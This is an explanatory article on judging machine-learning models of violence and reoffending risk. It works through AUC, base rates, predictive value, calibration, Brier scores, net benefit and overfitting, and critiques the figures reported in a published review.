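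Many of the differences between models are too small to matter. Only seven of the 29 AUCs in the table come with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In a Swedish study with 91 violent reoffenders, a neural network had an AUC of 0.72, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.79. That range includes more than half of the AUCs in the review, so an AUC of 0.75 rather than 0.72 is not enough on its own to prefer one model to another.

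### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and F1

The other measures depend on a cut-off. Take 1,000 released prisoners, of whom 200 commit a violent offence within two years, and a model that flags everyone above a chosen score:

| | Became violent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 146 | 216 | 362 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 584 | 638 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of violent people the model flags, here 146 of 200, or 73%. Specificity is the share of non-violent people it does not flag, here 584 of 800, also 73%. Accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, here 730 of 1,000, again 73%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who became violent, here 146 of 362, or 40%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUC of about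 0.81, which makes the invented model somewhat better than the typical one in the Oxford review.

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand and the most misleading. Someone who predicted that none of the 1,000 prisoners would be violent would be right about 800 of them. That 80% accuracy is higher than the model's, but the prediction identifies none of the violent prisoners. Its accuracy rises as violence becomes rarer, reaching 95% when 5 in 100 people become violent and 99% when 1 in 100 does.

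Tollenaar and van der Heijden report the "no information rate" next to their results, so readers can see how much a model improves on predicting the same outcome for everyone. Their support vector machine classified 77.0% of people correctly for violent reconviction, but predicting that nobody would be reconvicted would have been right for 76.1%. For sexual reconviction, that prediction would have been right for 95.8%, which five of the 11 methods equalled and none exceeded.

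Eight studies in the Oxford review have an accuracy figure but no AUC, with values from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures cannot be interpreted without the base rate. For the Ontario study of forensic patients, the review lists an accuracy of 0.57, yet 863 of the 1,240 patients had a violent charge, so predicting violence for every patient would have been correct 70% of the time. The 0.57 may be a balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Giving every patient the same prediction always scores 50% on that measure, so 0.57 would be slightly better. The review's table does not distinguish between accuracy and balanced accuracy.

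F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in a single figure. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the 1,000 prisoners, F1 is 292/562 = 0.52. F1 leaves out the 584 people the model correctly did not flag, so it avoids the main weakness of accuracy. But flagging everyone still gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the base rate. That is 0.67 when half the group is violent and 0.33 when a fifth is. The Oxford list gives an F1 of 0.62 for one American study of homicide offenders, with 168 cases. The study covered 320 offenders, and if the 168 were among them, flagging all 320 would have given 0.69. For the Korean model based on drawings, the review gives an F1 of 0.98 and no other performance figure.

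### Base rates and predictive value

A probation officer with a flagged client wants to know how likely it is that this person will be violent. That is the positive predictive value, which can be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and the base rate p:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a model with 73% sensitivity and 73% specificity in four groups of 10,000 people. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not become violent.

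| Base rate | Violent people flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,650 of 5,000 | 1,350 of 5,000 | 73% | 73% |
| 20% | 1,460 of 2,000 | 2,160 of 8,000 | 40% | 92% |
| 5% | 365 of 500 | 2,565 of 9,500 | 12.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 73 of 100 | 2,673 of 9,900 | 2.7% | 99.6% |

Every row shows the same model with the same AUC, but the share of flagged people who go on to be violent falls from three in four in the first group to 3 in 100 in the last. The high negative predictive values in the lower rows mostly reflect the low base rates. At a base rate of 1%, 99% of all people stay non-violent, compared with 99.6% of those the model does not flag.

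Odds give a quicker way to calculate the probability that a flagged person will be violent. A flag multiplies the person's odds of violence by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.73/0.27 = 2.7. At a base rate of 20%, the odds are 0.25 before the flag and 0.25 × 2.7 = 0.68 after it, which is a probability of 0.68/1.68 = 40%.

To use the accuracy figures, a reader needs the base rate of violent reoffending for the group in question, and published rates vary a lot. Tollenaar and van der Heijden found that 22.4% of Dutch adults with a violent offence had another violent conviction within four years. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2011) followed 1,225 male prisoners in the United Kingdom for an average of 3.3 years after release, and the Oxford review lists 343 violent reconvictions (28%). In Washington, about 9% of offenders had a violent felony conviction within three years. According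 to Lin et al. (2020), the rate of violent rearrest was 11% in widely used data on people assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program.

For patients, the figures depend even more on the setting. About 30% of the Chinese inpatients with schizophrenia in the study described earlier were aggressive in hospital. Violence is much rarer among people with mental disorders generally. Kozhevnikova and colleagues' preprint gives rates below 10% for schizophrenia spectrum and personality disorders and below 5% for other disorders, but doesn't specify the period.

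The last column of the next table shows how often a flag from the 73% model would be right in each group.

| Group | Outcome | Base rate | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatients with schizophrenia, China | Aggression in hospital | 30% | 54% |
| Released male prisoners, United Kingdom | Violent reconviction, 3.3 years on average | 28% | 51% |
| Violent offenders, Netherlands | Violent reconviction, 4 years | 22.4% | 44% |
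| People assessed with COMPAS, United States | Violent rearrest | 11% | 25% |
| Offenders, Washington State | Violent felony conviction, 3 years | about 9% | 21% |
| Sexual offenders, Netherlands | Sexual reconviction, 4 years | 5.2% | 13% |
| People with mental disorders other than schizophrenia spectrum or personality disorders | Violence | below 5% | below 12.5% |

Differences in samples and definitions explain part of the gap between the Dutch and Washington rates. The Dutch researchers studied people who had already committed a violent offence and counted threats as violence, whereas the Washington researchers included people convicted of drug and property crimes and counted only felonies. The hospital rate of 30% covers a whole stay, but a nurse may want to know about the next 24 hours. If first incidents were spread evenly over a stay of 30 days, only about 1.2% of the patients not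 yet aggressive would have one on a given day. A daily alarm would then produce around 30 false alarms for each real case, as in the last row of the earlier table.

Tools in use have produced results similar to these calculations. The Washington score placed 16% of offenders, about 8,300 people, in its "high violent" group. Of these, 23% were convicted of a new violent felony within three years, so about 6,400 were not. The group included roughly 40% of all those who committed violent felonies. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores with two-year outcomes for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that predictions of violent reoffending were right 20% of the time. The base rate was 11%, so a flagged defendant's odds of violent reoffending were roughly double the average.

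Established risk assessment instruments show a similar pattern. *The key role of base rates* (2025), a review of 102 studies, found median AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for four of them, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. With recent base rates, the positive predictive value was between 21.8% and 24.1% for violent offences and between 3.2% and 13.3% for sexual offences. The review recommends that any report on an individual give the positive predictive value and discuss what it means for the case. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* argues that if the rate of violence among "high risk" patients varies with the rate in the wider group, nobody can reliably estimate a patient's probability of violence without a local base rate.

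A service can improve the predictive value of its flags by raising the cut-off, but it will then miss more people who become violent. With the bell curves that give 73% for both sensitivity and specificity, raising the cut-off until specificity reaches 95% lowers sensitivity to 34%. At a base rate of 5%, the share of flags that are correct rises from 12.5% to 26%, but the model misses 331 of the 500 people who become violent, up from 135.

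### Whether 31% means 31 in 100

Calibration measures how closely a model's predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 31 of every 100 people with a forecast of 0.31 become violent. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Researchers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of violent and non-violent people to give the rare outcome more weight. If the real base rate is 20%, this multiplies everyone's predicted odds by four unless the researchers correct for it. Daniel's forecast would rise from 0.31 to 0.64, but the AUC would hardly change. A probation officer who relied on the 0.64 would think Daniel was more likely than not to commit violence.

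A calibration plot is the usual check. The researcher sorts people by forecast, divides them into groups, and plots the average forecast in each group against the share who became violent. With perfect calibration, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in five equal groups:

| Group | Average forecast | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 4% | 9% |
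| 2 | 10% | 14% |
| 3 | 17% | 18% |
| 4 | 27% | 25% |
| 5 (highest) | 42% | 34% |

The average forecast and the average outcome are both 20%, but the model's forecasts are too extreme. It underestimates the risk of the lowest group by more than half and overestimates that of the highest by eight percentage points, a common pattern in overfitted models. A plot of forecasts against outcomes also needs enough people in each group. If the top group has 50 people and 20 of them become violent, the observed rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 54%, so forecasts of 30% and 50% would fit equally well.

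Poor calibration is often fixable. Tollenaar and van der Heijden adjusted some of their models by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores to probabilities. This doesn't change the order in which people are ranked, so the AUC stays the same. But fitting the curve requires outcome data from the group the model will be used on, which a service that has just bought a model may not have.

Kozhevnikova and colleagues report that eight of the 38 studies assessed calibration. Their table lists seven that published a calibration statistic or plot, all in the violent recidivism group, and two more that calculated a statistic without publishing it. None of the reviewed models for inpatient violence, extremism or a first attack on a partner has a published calibration result, so users have no evidence that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

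### Testing a claim about calibration

Three of the seven studies report calibration figures: a Brier score of 0.17 and root mean square errors (RMSE) of 0.21 and 0.40. The review says that "calibration performance was similar" across them.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with violence counted as 1 and no violence as 0:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

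If Daniel becomes violent, his forecast of 0.31 adds (0.31 − 1)² = 0.48 to the sum. If he does not, it adds 0.31² = 0.10. A lower Brier score is better. The RMSE is the square root of the Brier score, so an RMSE of 0.40 is a Brier score of 0.16, and an RMSE of 0.21 is a Brier score of 0.044. As Brier scores, the three results are 0.044, 0.16 and 0.17, so the lowest is about a quarter of each of the other two.

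Brier scores depend strongly on the base rate. Suppose a forecast gives everyone the base rate p as their probability of becoming violent. The share p who become violent each score (1 − p)², and the share 1 − p who do not each score p². The average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 if half the group becomes violent, 0.16 at a base rate of 20%, and 0.0475 at 5%. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecast's score improves as violence becomes rarer, even though it gives everyone the same probability.

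In the Dutch data on sexual offences, a constant forecast would have given an RMSE of 0.20. A single decision tree and linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, both had an RMSE of 0.202. Yet the tree's AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, while linear discriminant analysis had an AUC of 0.725. Tollenaar and van der Heijden picked their preferred models by averaging AUC, accuracy and 1 − RMSE. Logistic regression had a lower AUC for sexual offences (0.613) than for violent ones (0.739). It still scored higher on the average for sexual offences (0.789 against 0.708), because their lower base rate improved its accuracy and RMSE.

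A constant forecast would achieve the three scores in the Oxford review if the base rates were about 5%, 20% and 22%, so we can't judge the models without the real base rates.

The RMSE of 0.40 is for Tollenaar and van der Heijden's support vector machine. The exact value was 0.405, which is equivalent to a Brier score of 0.164. In their test group, 23.9% of people were reconvicted of a violent offence, so forecasting a 23.9% risk for everyone would have scored 0.182. The model's score was about 10% lower. Kozhevnikova and colleagues appear to have made two mistakes with this study. Their rule was to list the best black-box model, but AdaBoost, a boosting method, did slightly better on AUC (0.740 against 0.726) and RMSE (0.395). They also list 380 cases and 6 predictors, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden's paper describes more than 20 predictors for violent reconviction and a training set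 of 10,000 people, about 2,240 of whom would have been cases. The smallest number of predictors in the review is therefore probably 9, not 6.

The Brier score of 0.17 comes from *Can Machine Learning Improve Screening for Targeted Delinquency Prevention Programs?* (Pelham, Petras and Pardini, 2019), which used teachers' ratings of fifth-grade boys in Pittsburgh to predict who would have three or more violent charges by the age of 30. The Oxford review counts this as recidivism, but the boys were a school sample that deliberately included more of those with early conduct problems. Of the 864 boys analysed, 27% had the outcome, a higher rate than would be found among all Pittsburgh schoolboys. Forecasting a 27% risk for every boy would score 0.197. The neural network's 0.17 is about 14% better, but its confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.19, so the real improvement could be very small.

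The RMSE of 0.21 is harder to explain. *Isolating modeling effects in offender risk assessment* (Hamilton, Neuilly and colleagues, 2015) compared a neural network, classification trees and random forests with logistic regression on 297,600 Washington offenders. The closest available base rate is 9%, for violent felonies in the state's own evaluation. At that rate, a constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.082, so the neural network's 0.044 (the square of 0.21) would almost halve the error. That is not credible for a model with an AUC of 0.73, since the Dutch model with the same AUC reduced the error by only a tenth. Violence was probably rarer in Hamilton's data, at around 5%, perhaps because of a narrower definition or a shorter follow-up. The model would then have done little better than a constant forecast.

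| Study | Brier score | Constant forecast at the real base rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | 0.044 | 0.048 if the base rate was 5%, 0.082 if it was 9% | 7% or 46% |
| Tollenaar and van der Heijden | 0.164 | 0.182 | 10% |
| Pelham and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.197 | 14% |

Contrary to the review's remark, the Brier scores are not similar once they are on one scale, and most of the difference between them comes from how common violence was. A Brier score also doesn't measure calibration alone, because it improves both when a model separates people better and when its probabilities are more accurate. Giving everyone the overall rate of violence as their predicted risk is perfectly calibrated, but it has an AUC of 0.5 because it doesn't separate people at all.

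Two of the three studies also report a calibration error, which measures calibration directly. It is the average gap between the forecast and observed rates, which Tollenaar and van der Heijden calculated in a moving window of 100 people. Hamilton's network and the Dutch support vector machine have similar figures, 0.05 and 0.06, but the measure also depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 22%, chance alone makes the observed rate in 100 people differ from the true rate by about three percentage points on average, so the error of 0.033 for the best-calibrated Dutch models for violence is about as low as possible. At a base rate of 5%, chance accounts for less than two points. If 5% was the rate in Washington, an average gap of five points would be as large as the risk the model was estimating.

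### Whether acting on the flags does more good than harm

None of these figures takes into account that a missed assault and a false alarm have different costs. Net benefit does. It requires a threshold probability, which is the lowest risk at which a service would want to act. A threshold of 10% means that the service would accept up to nine false alarms to reach one person who would have been violent, and a threshold of 20% means up to four. The formula for a group of n people is:

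net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, the model with 73% sensitivity and specificity flags 36.5 of the 50 people who become violent and 256.5 of the others. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a true positive, so the net benefit per 1,000 people is 36.5 − 256.5/9 = 8.0. This is equivalent to finding eight violent people without any false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm counts as a quarter of a true positive, and the net benefit is 36.5 − 256.5/4 = −27.6, so the service would do better to ignore the model. The net benefit changes sign at 12.5%, the positive predictive value of the flag, because acting on a flag is only worthwhile if the average risk among flagged people is above the threshold.

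The comparison should include acting on everyone and acting on no one, as well as the stricter cut-off with 34% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| Policy | Net benefit per 1,000 at a 10% threshold | Net benefit per 1,000 at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 |
| Act on everyone | −55.6 | −187.5 |
| Flag with 73% sensitivity and 73% specificity | 8.0 | −27.6 |
| Flag with 34% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 11.6 | 5.0 |

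The stricter cut-off is better at both thresholds, even though it misses two-thirds of the violent people. The AUC does not reflect this difference, because both flags come from the same model and so share one AUC.

Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and it should reflect what happens to the people flagged. An extra phone call from a probation officer might justify 10%. Keeping someone in prison for longer would require a far higher threshold, and at 50% the first flag has a net benefit of −220 per 1,000. The person harmed by a false alarm is usually not the one who chooses the threshold. The formula also assumes that flagging a violent person does some good, so even a perfect flag has no benefit if the treatment or supervision on offer prevents no violence.

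Calibration matters because a service that wants to act at a 20% risk will set its cut-off at a forecast of 0.20. If the model was trained on equal numbers of violent and non-violent cases and not corrected, people with a real risk of about 6% will reach that cut-off, and the service will act on many more people than it intended.

Kozhevnikova and colleagues conclude that the models have "poor clinical utility", but their tables contain no net benefit figures. They base this conclusion on weaknesses in the studies, such as small samples and a lack of testing on new groups. To estimate the benefit of a particular model, a service would need the model's sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off and the base rate of violence among its own clients, none of which can be worked out from an AUC of 0.76.

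## Checking for overfitting

A flexible model nearly always predicts better for the people in its training data than for anyone else, because some of the patterns it learns arose by chance and do not recur in other people. Statisticians call this difference in performance optimism. Readers need to know how much optimism inflates each AUC before comparing them.

### How a model memorises a small sample

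Suppose a decision tree with no limit on the number of questions is trained on 100 former prisoners, 20 of whom became violent. The first few questions will probably concern things that matter, such as a previous assault. After that, each branch holds only a handful of people, but the algorithm still looks for the question that separates them best. If Daniel, a 27-year-old who became violent, shares a branch with two men aged 29 and 34 who did not, the algorithm adds the question "under 28?" and classifies all three correctly. Nothing suggests that 28 is an important age for anybody else, but the tree will predict violence for the next 27-year-old on that branch because of Daniel.

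The more predictors are tested, the more likely it is that one will match the outcome by chance. Suppose someone adds the results of 200 coin tosses to each of the 100 records. A coin toss has a true AUC of 0.50, but in a sample this small, the share of heads on the best of the 200 tosses will typically differ by more than 35 percentage points between violent and non-violent people, which is an AUC of about 0.68. That is close to some of the published figures for violence.

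### What cross-validation estimates

In k-fold cross-validation, every person gets a prediction from a model trained without their record. When Daniel is in the test slice, nothing in the training data leads the tree to include the question about being under 28, so it has to predict his outcome without it. Subtracting the cross-validated AUC from the training AUC estimates the optimism.

In *The Lack of Cross-Validation Can Lead to Inflated Results and Spurious Conclusions*, Bokhari and Hubert (2018) describe the compromise in choosing k, the number of folds. With k = 2, each model trains on only half the data, so the estimated accuracy tends to be too low. Leaving out one person at a time removes almost all of that bias, but the result can vary more from sample to sample. Ten folds is a common choice.

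Researchers can test a random forest without setting aside separate data. Each tree is trained on a random sample, drawn with replacement, the same size as the full dataset. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the people, so researchers can score each person using only the trees trained without their record. The accuracy of these scores is called the out-of-bag estimate.

### The MacArthur data, before and after

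Bokhari and Hubert applied these methods to data from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which had produced a commercial tool called the Classification of Violence Risk (COVR). The study followed 939 patients aged 18 to 40 for 20 weeks after they left psychiatric hospitals in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts. In that time 176 of them (18.7%) injured someone, committed a sexual assault, or attacked or threatened someone with a weapon.

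The original researchers started with 134 possible risk factors, which gave them 1.3 violent patients per factor. They dropped 28 factors that would be hard to collect in a clinic and built ten tree models from the rest, forcing each to begin with a different question. Adding up the ten results gave an AUC of 0.88, and adding up only five of them did just as well. The final tool sorts patients into five groups, with rates of violence from 1% to 76%. The researchers calculated the AUC and these rates on the same 939 patients they had used to build the trees, because they thought that holding some back would waste data.

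A model built from all 134 factors and another built from the 106 convenient ones seemed about equally accurate, but their predictions correlated at only 0.52. This was a warning sign at the time, because two models that had each fitted different chance patterns in the data would give the same result. The original team concluded instead that each model had captured a different real process.

Bokhari and Hubert worked with 31 of the factors. They first let a single tree split until a branch could hold one patient, the default in some software. This tree misclassified 8 of the 939 patients and had an AUC of 0.999. In cross-validation, however, it misclassified 29.6% of them, whereas predicting that nobody would be violent would have misclassified 18.7%. When they required at least 48 patients in each branch, the tree shrank to three questions, and its cross-validated error was 17.9%.

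A random forest of 1,000 trees also did much worse on patients it was not trained on. It classified all 657 training patients correctly, which implies an AUC of 1. Of the other 282 patients, 57 became violent, but the model flagged only two patients, one of them correctly. When the cut-off was lowered from 50% to 37%, twice the base rate, it flagged 23 patients, 15 of them correctly. The out-of-bag AUC for all 939 patients was 0.75.

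| Model | AUC on its own training data | AUC on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree, branches of one patient allowed | 0.999 | Not reported; error rose from 0.9% to 29.6% |
| Random forest | 1 (every patient classified correctly) | 0.75, out-of-bag |
| Original COVR | 0.88 | 0.58 to 0.77, in five studies by various teams |

The forest's AUC fell by 0.25. The COVR's fell by between 0.11 and 0.30 in five later studies, although some of that drop may reflect differences between their patients and the original ones.

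Reviewers can miss this kind of problem. In their 2022 review, Watts and colleagues list "bootstrapping" (repeated resampling of the same patients) as the validation method for the original MacArthur models, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82. According to Bokhari and Hubert, the original team used the bootstrap only to put confidence intervals around the rates of violence in the risk groups, which does not correct the AUCs for overfitting.

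### How researchers spoil the estimate

Cross-validation works only if the test slice has not influenced the model. The most common mistake, known as data leakage, is to choose the predictors using the whole dataset and cross-validate afterwards. For example, a researcher might pick the ten of the 200 coins that best separate the 20 violent people from the other 80, and then count how many of the ten point towards violence for each person. That count would have an AUC of about 0.9. Cross-validating it would give nearly the same figure, because the researcher used the people in every test slice to choose the coins. If the researcher instead chose the coins again within each training portion, the AUC would average 0.50.

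Kozhevnikova and colleagues found that for eight models, researchers had picked predictors by testing each one separately against the outcome. The review does not record whether they did this using all the data or only the training portions, so it is unclear whether it did any harm.

Bokhari and Hubert's own results also have this problem. They took their 31 predictors from the original MacArthur analysis, which had identified them in the same 939 patients, so their 0.75 is probably a little high. They then removed seven predictors that seemed unhelpful in the out-of-bag data and reported that the error rate on the same data fell from 19.2% to 18.6%.

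Tuning causes a similar leak. Most black-box models have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the minimum branch size of a tree. If someone tries 60 branch sizes, cross-validates each and reports the lowest error, that error is low partly by luck. Bokhari and Hubert's 17.9% error rate is an example. Researchers can avoid this by tuning on slices of the training data and then testing once on people whose data weren't used in the tuning.

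Copied records are a cruder source of leakage. If researchers balance a dataset by duplicating the violent cases before they split it, the same person's record can appear in both the training and test data, and the model scores well just by recognising it.

Reporting the best of many models inflates the measured accuracy, just as tuning on the test data does. Suppose seven algorithms all have a true AUC of 0.70, and each test result is off by about 0.05 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the best of the seven will score 0.77 on average. In practice the researcher tests all seven on the same people, so the errors are partly shared and the inflation is smaller. If the researcher picks the best model using only the training data and tests only that one, its score is not inflated by the selection.

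The median AUC of 0.76 in the review by Kozhevnikova and colleagues is based only on the best black-box model from each paper. The effect of this selection varies between papers. In the Canadian study of 275 patients with schizophrenia, Parsaei and colleagues list seven methods with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.64, so the choice among them would have made little difference.

### Events per variable

The risk of overfitting grows with the number of predictors and shrinks with the number of people who had the outcome. Events per variable (EPV) is the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number of predictors. Kozhevnikova and colleagues apply a minimum EPV of 10 for regression and 20 for more complex methods. The threshold of 20 has weak support, because one of the two papers they cite for it is, judging by its title, a study of logistic regression.

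van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, tested directly how much data different methods need. They started from three groups of patients, with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury or minor head injury, and copied the records to make artificial groups of 17,000 to 26,000. They then generated new outcomes from a known model, so that they knew the truth. They trained five methods on samples of increasing size, tested each on the half of the data they had held back, and repeated this 100 times. A method had enough data once its AUC on the training sample was less than 0.01 above its AUC on the other half.

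Logistic regression generally needed about 20 to 50 events per variable to keep overfitting low. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines often still overfitted too much at 200. In the data on brain injury patients, regression needed 18 to 23 events per variable. The random forest kept overfitting low only when another random forest had generated the outcomes, and it then needed 163.

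A random forest scores almost perfectly on its training data however well it predicts new cases, as the MacArthur forest did, so its optimism is bound to be large. On the held-back half, the forests did about as well as regression. The simulation therefore gives a strong reason to disregard a forest's training AUC, but it does not show that forests with fewer than 200 events per variable predict badly. The copying also probably helped the flexible methods on the held-back half, because both halves contained the same patients' characteristics.

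The statistician Richard Riley and colleagues reject fixed thresholds altogether, because the data a model needs also depend on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors can explain it. For regression, one of their formulas for the minimum number of people is:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

P is the number of predictors. S is usually set to 0.9, which limits overfitting to about 10%. R² (the Cox-Snell version) measures how much of the outcome the model is expected to explain. For 20 predictors that achieve 15% of the highest possible R², the formula requires about 3,560 people at a base rate of 5%, or 9 events per variable. It requires about 1,800 people (18 events per variable) at a base rate of 20%, and about 1,500 people (37 events per variable) at 50%. A threshold of 10 events per variable would therefore be strict enough at a base rate of 5% but far too low at 50%. The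 formula does not apply to random forests or neural networks.

Even judged by the simple thresholds, the models in the Oxford review do poorly. The text of the review and its main table disagree about how poorly:

| Events per variable | Models, according to the text | Models, counted from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 to 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Below 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Unknown | 9 | 14 |

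Both columns add up to 40. They would agree if one model moved from the top row and five from the bottom row into "below 10", but nothing in the table justifies moving them. At least one of the unknowns belongs there, because the Pittsburgh study of schoolboys had about 233 cases and 43 predictors, or 5.4 events per variable. Six of the other unknowns use text or images, where it is unclear what to count as a predictor, since a set of medical notes might contain thousands of different words. Only one of the 40 models, the American two-year forecast with 8,526 cases, has more than 200 events per variable.

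### The Zurich model: 29.4 or 0.14

Sonnweber and colleagues tried to tell violent from non-violent offenders at the Zurich clinic. Their model is one of the seven with more than 20 events per variable. The Oxford review lists 294 events and 10 predictors, or 29.4 events per variable, but neither count is the right one to use.

According to Parsaei and colleagues, the Zurich team started with 519 predictors and used a random forest to select the 10. All 519 count, because each could have fitted the data by chance. The number of events is also misleading here, because violence was the more common outcome and the smaller group limits what a model can learn. The sample had only 75 non-violent patients, and adding more violent ones would do little to help the algorithm recognise a non-violent offender. Dividing 75 by 519 gives 0.14 non-violent patients per predictor, about 200 times less than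 29.4.

The percentages that Parsaei and colleagues list for this study can be converted back into patient counts. For six of the seven algorithms, they fit a group of 258 people, 207 violent and 51 non-violent. That is 70% of the sample, so it is evidently the training part, which leaves 111 people for the final test, about 24 of them non-violent. The percentages for the seventh and best algorithm, gradient boosting, match a sensitivity of 64 of 88 (72.73%), a specificity of 56 of 89 (62.92%) and predictive values of 64 of 97 (65.98%) and 56 of 80 (70.00%). The final test would then have had 88 records in one group and 89 in the other, but the whole study had only 75 non-violent patients.

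The most likely explanation is that the researchers added copied or artificial records to the smaller group. They seem to have split the data before doing this, which would have kept copies of training patients out of the test set. But the confidence interval for the AUC of 0.76 (0.69 to 0.83) is as narrow as it would be with 89 separate non-violent people. With 24, it would be at least as wide as 0.67 to 0.86.

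The AUC may also be somewhat too high. Parsaei and colleagues do not make clear whether the forest chose the 10 predictors using only the training part or all the patients. If it used all of them, the final test was not independent. Another paper lists an AUC of 0.80 for the same model, the best of the seven. That may be its score in the training part, in which case its AUC fell by 0.04 on new patients.

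### Four AUCs above 0.90

Five models in the Oxford review have an AUC above 0.90. One of them, by Barzman and colleagues, has been tested at another site, and the next section covers that test. The other four have not been tested externally, and the likely explanation for the high AUC is different for each.

**Physical aggression in forensic patients with schizophrenia (0.91).** *The HARM models* (Watts, Mamak and colleagues, 2023) predicted aggression among 151 patients at 4, 12 and 18 months, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly. The Oxford review lists 26 events and 67 predictors, or 0.4 events per variable, the lowest ratio in its table. The predictors the team singled out, such as poor impulse control, substance abuse and not taking medication, are plausible, so the model may well have found something real, but the sample is too small to show how much.

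Between 6.0% and 11.6% of the patients in the test set were physically aggressive, depending on the follow-up. That is three to five people if the team held back 30% of its patients, as Watts had in the Ontario study. With only three, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the middle would lower the AUC by about 0.17. The interval in the Oxford review, 0.87 to 0.95, is too narrow for a test with so few aggressive patients. Even a test on all 26 events and 125 other patients would give an interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.99. The published interval may instead describe how much the result varied when the team resampled the same patients. The researchers call for larger samples.

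There may also be some selection, because the Oxford team's rule was to list each follow-up period as a separate model, but this study has one row for three periods.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain the AUC of 0.96 for predicting aggression in a Chinese psychiatric hospital. *Application of machine learning in predicting aggressive behaviors from hospitalized patients* included 611 aggressive patients and used only 19 predictors. The team split the patients at random, trained and tuned its models on 70% of them, and tested the models on the other 30%. The random forest's AUC was 0.949 in cross-validation and did not fall in the test, where it was 0.955.

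However, the predictors are suspiciously informative. Even lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, reached an AUC of 0.90. A history of attacks was on file for 75% of the aggressive patients and 36% of the others, so this yes-or-no predictor alone gives an AUC of 0.70. Another predictor was whether the patient was on a closed or an open ward, which staff may decide partly in response to aggression. Staff collected the predictors within three days of a patient joining the study, but the outcome covered the whole hospital stay, so some of the aggression may have happened before then. The same 12 doctors and nurses carried out all the assessments, so whoever rated aggression before discharge may have known the earlier answers.

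The forest may have outperformed lasso because aggressive patients' scores on a scale of social support were more spread out. Their average was almost the same as other patients' (23.9 and 24.3), but their standard deviation was 3.6, against 2.4. Very low and very high scores were therefore both more common among aggressive patients, a pattern that a forest can use but a straight-line method like lasso cannot. The pattern might be a real feature of these patients or a product of how this hospital's staff filled in the questionnaires, and testing on a random split of one hospital's patients cannot show which.

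**Violence in Colombia (0.96).** Santamaría-García and colleagues' neural network used 162 predictors and had 2,117 cases, or 13.1 events per variable. With so many cases, a lucky test set cannot explain a figure this high. If the 0.96 came from the training data, overfitting could explain much of it, since performance estimates for neural networks in the simulation by van der Ploeg and colleagues were still optimistic at far more events per variable. Kozhevnikova and colleagues describe internal AUCs in one caption as performance "on the training dataset", but this may be loose wording, because they also report that every study had some internal validation.

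The other possibility is that the predictors partly contain the outcome. The paper's title refers to "factors associated with violence", which suggests the study compared people by their past violence. If the same interview covered both a person's violence and their circumstances, some answers about their circumstances could reveal whether they had been violent.

**Crimes in Brazil (0.99).** Santos and colleagues used XGBoost with nine predictors. The Oxford review doesn't give the number of cases, but with so few predictors the model is unlikely to have overfitted unless there were very few cases. The model appears to sort crimes by cause, which may be an easy task. The weapon, the place and the relationship between victim and offender could be nearly enough to tell whether a killing was domestic or drug-related, but they wouldn't help to forecast who will kill. The paper's title mentions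 an "unbalanced dataset", so it is worth checking whether the team copied the rarer crimes before splitting the data into training and test sets. If so, the test set would include copies of training cases, which would inflate the 0.99.

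## Testing a model in a new place or period

When researchers split one hospital's patients at random, the training and test patients share the same wards, staff, forms and years. External validation changes at least one of these. In temporal validation, researchers test the finished model on people the same service saw later. In geographic validation, they test it on people from another hospital, county or country. The geographic test is usually harder because the records change along with the people.

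Kozhevnikova and colleagues found external validation in only three of the 38 studies they reviewed. The results they list for two of the three are wrong or doubtful, and they left out a Dutch study that tested models from two hospitals on each other's data.

### Why models do worse elsewhere

Suppose the probation service that built Daniel's model gives it to a service in another region, where the people supervised may be different. If the new service supervises only men with a conviction for assault, "previous assault" is true of all of them and can't help the model distinguish higher-risk men from lower-risk men, so the AUC falls. A predictor can also become weaker. If every prisoner with a drinking problem gets good treatment before release, a drinking problem may add little to the risk of violence.

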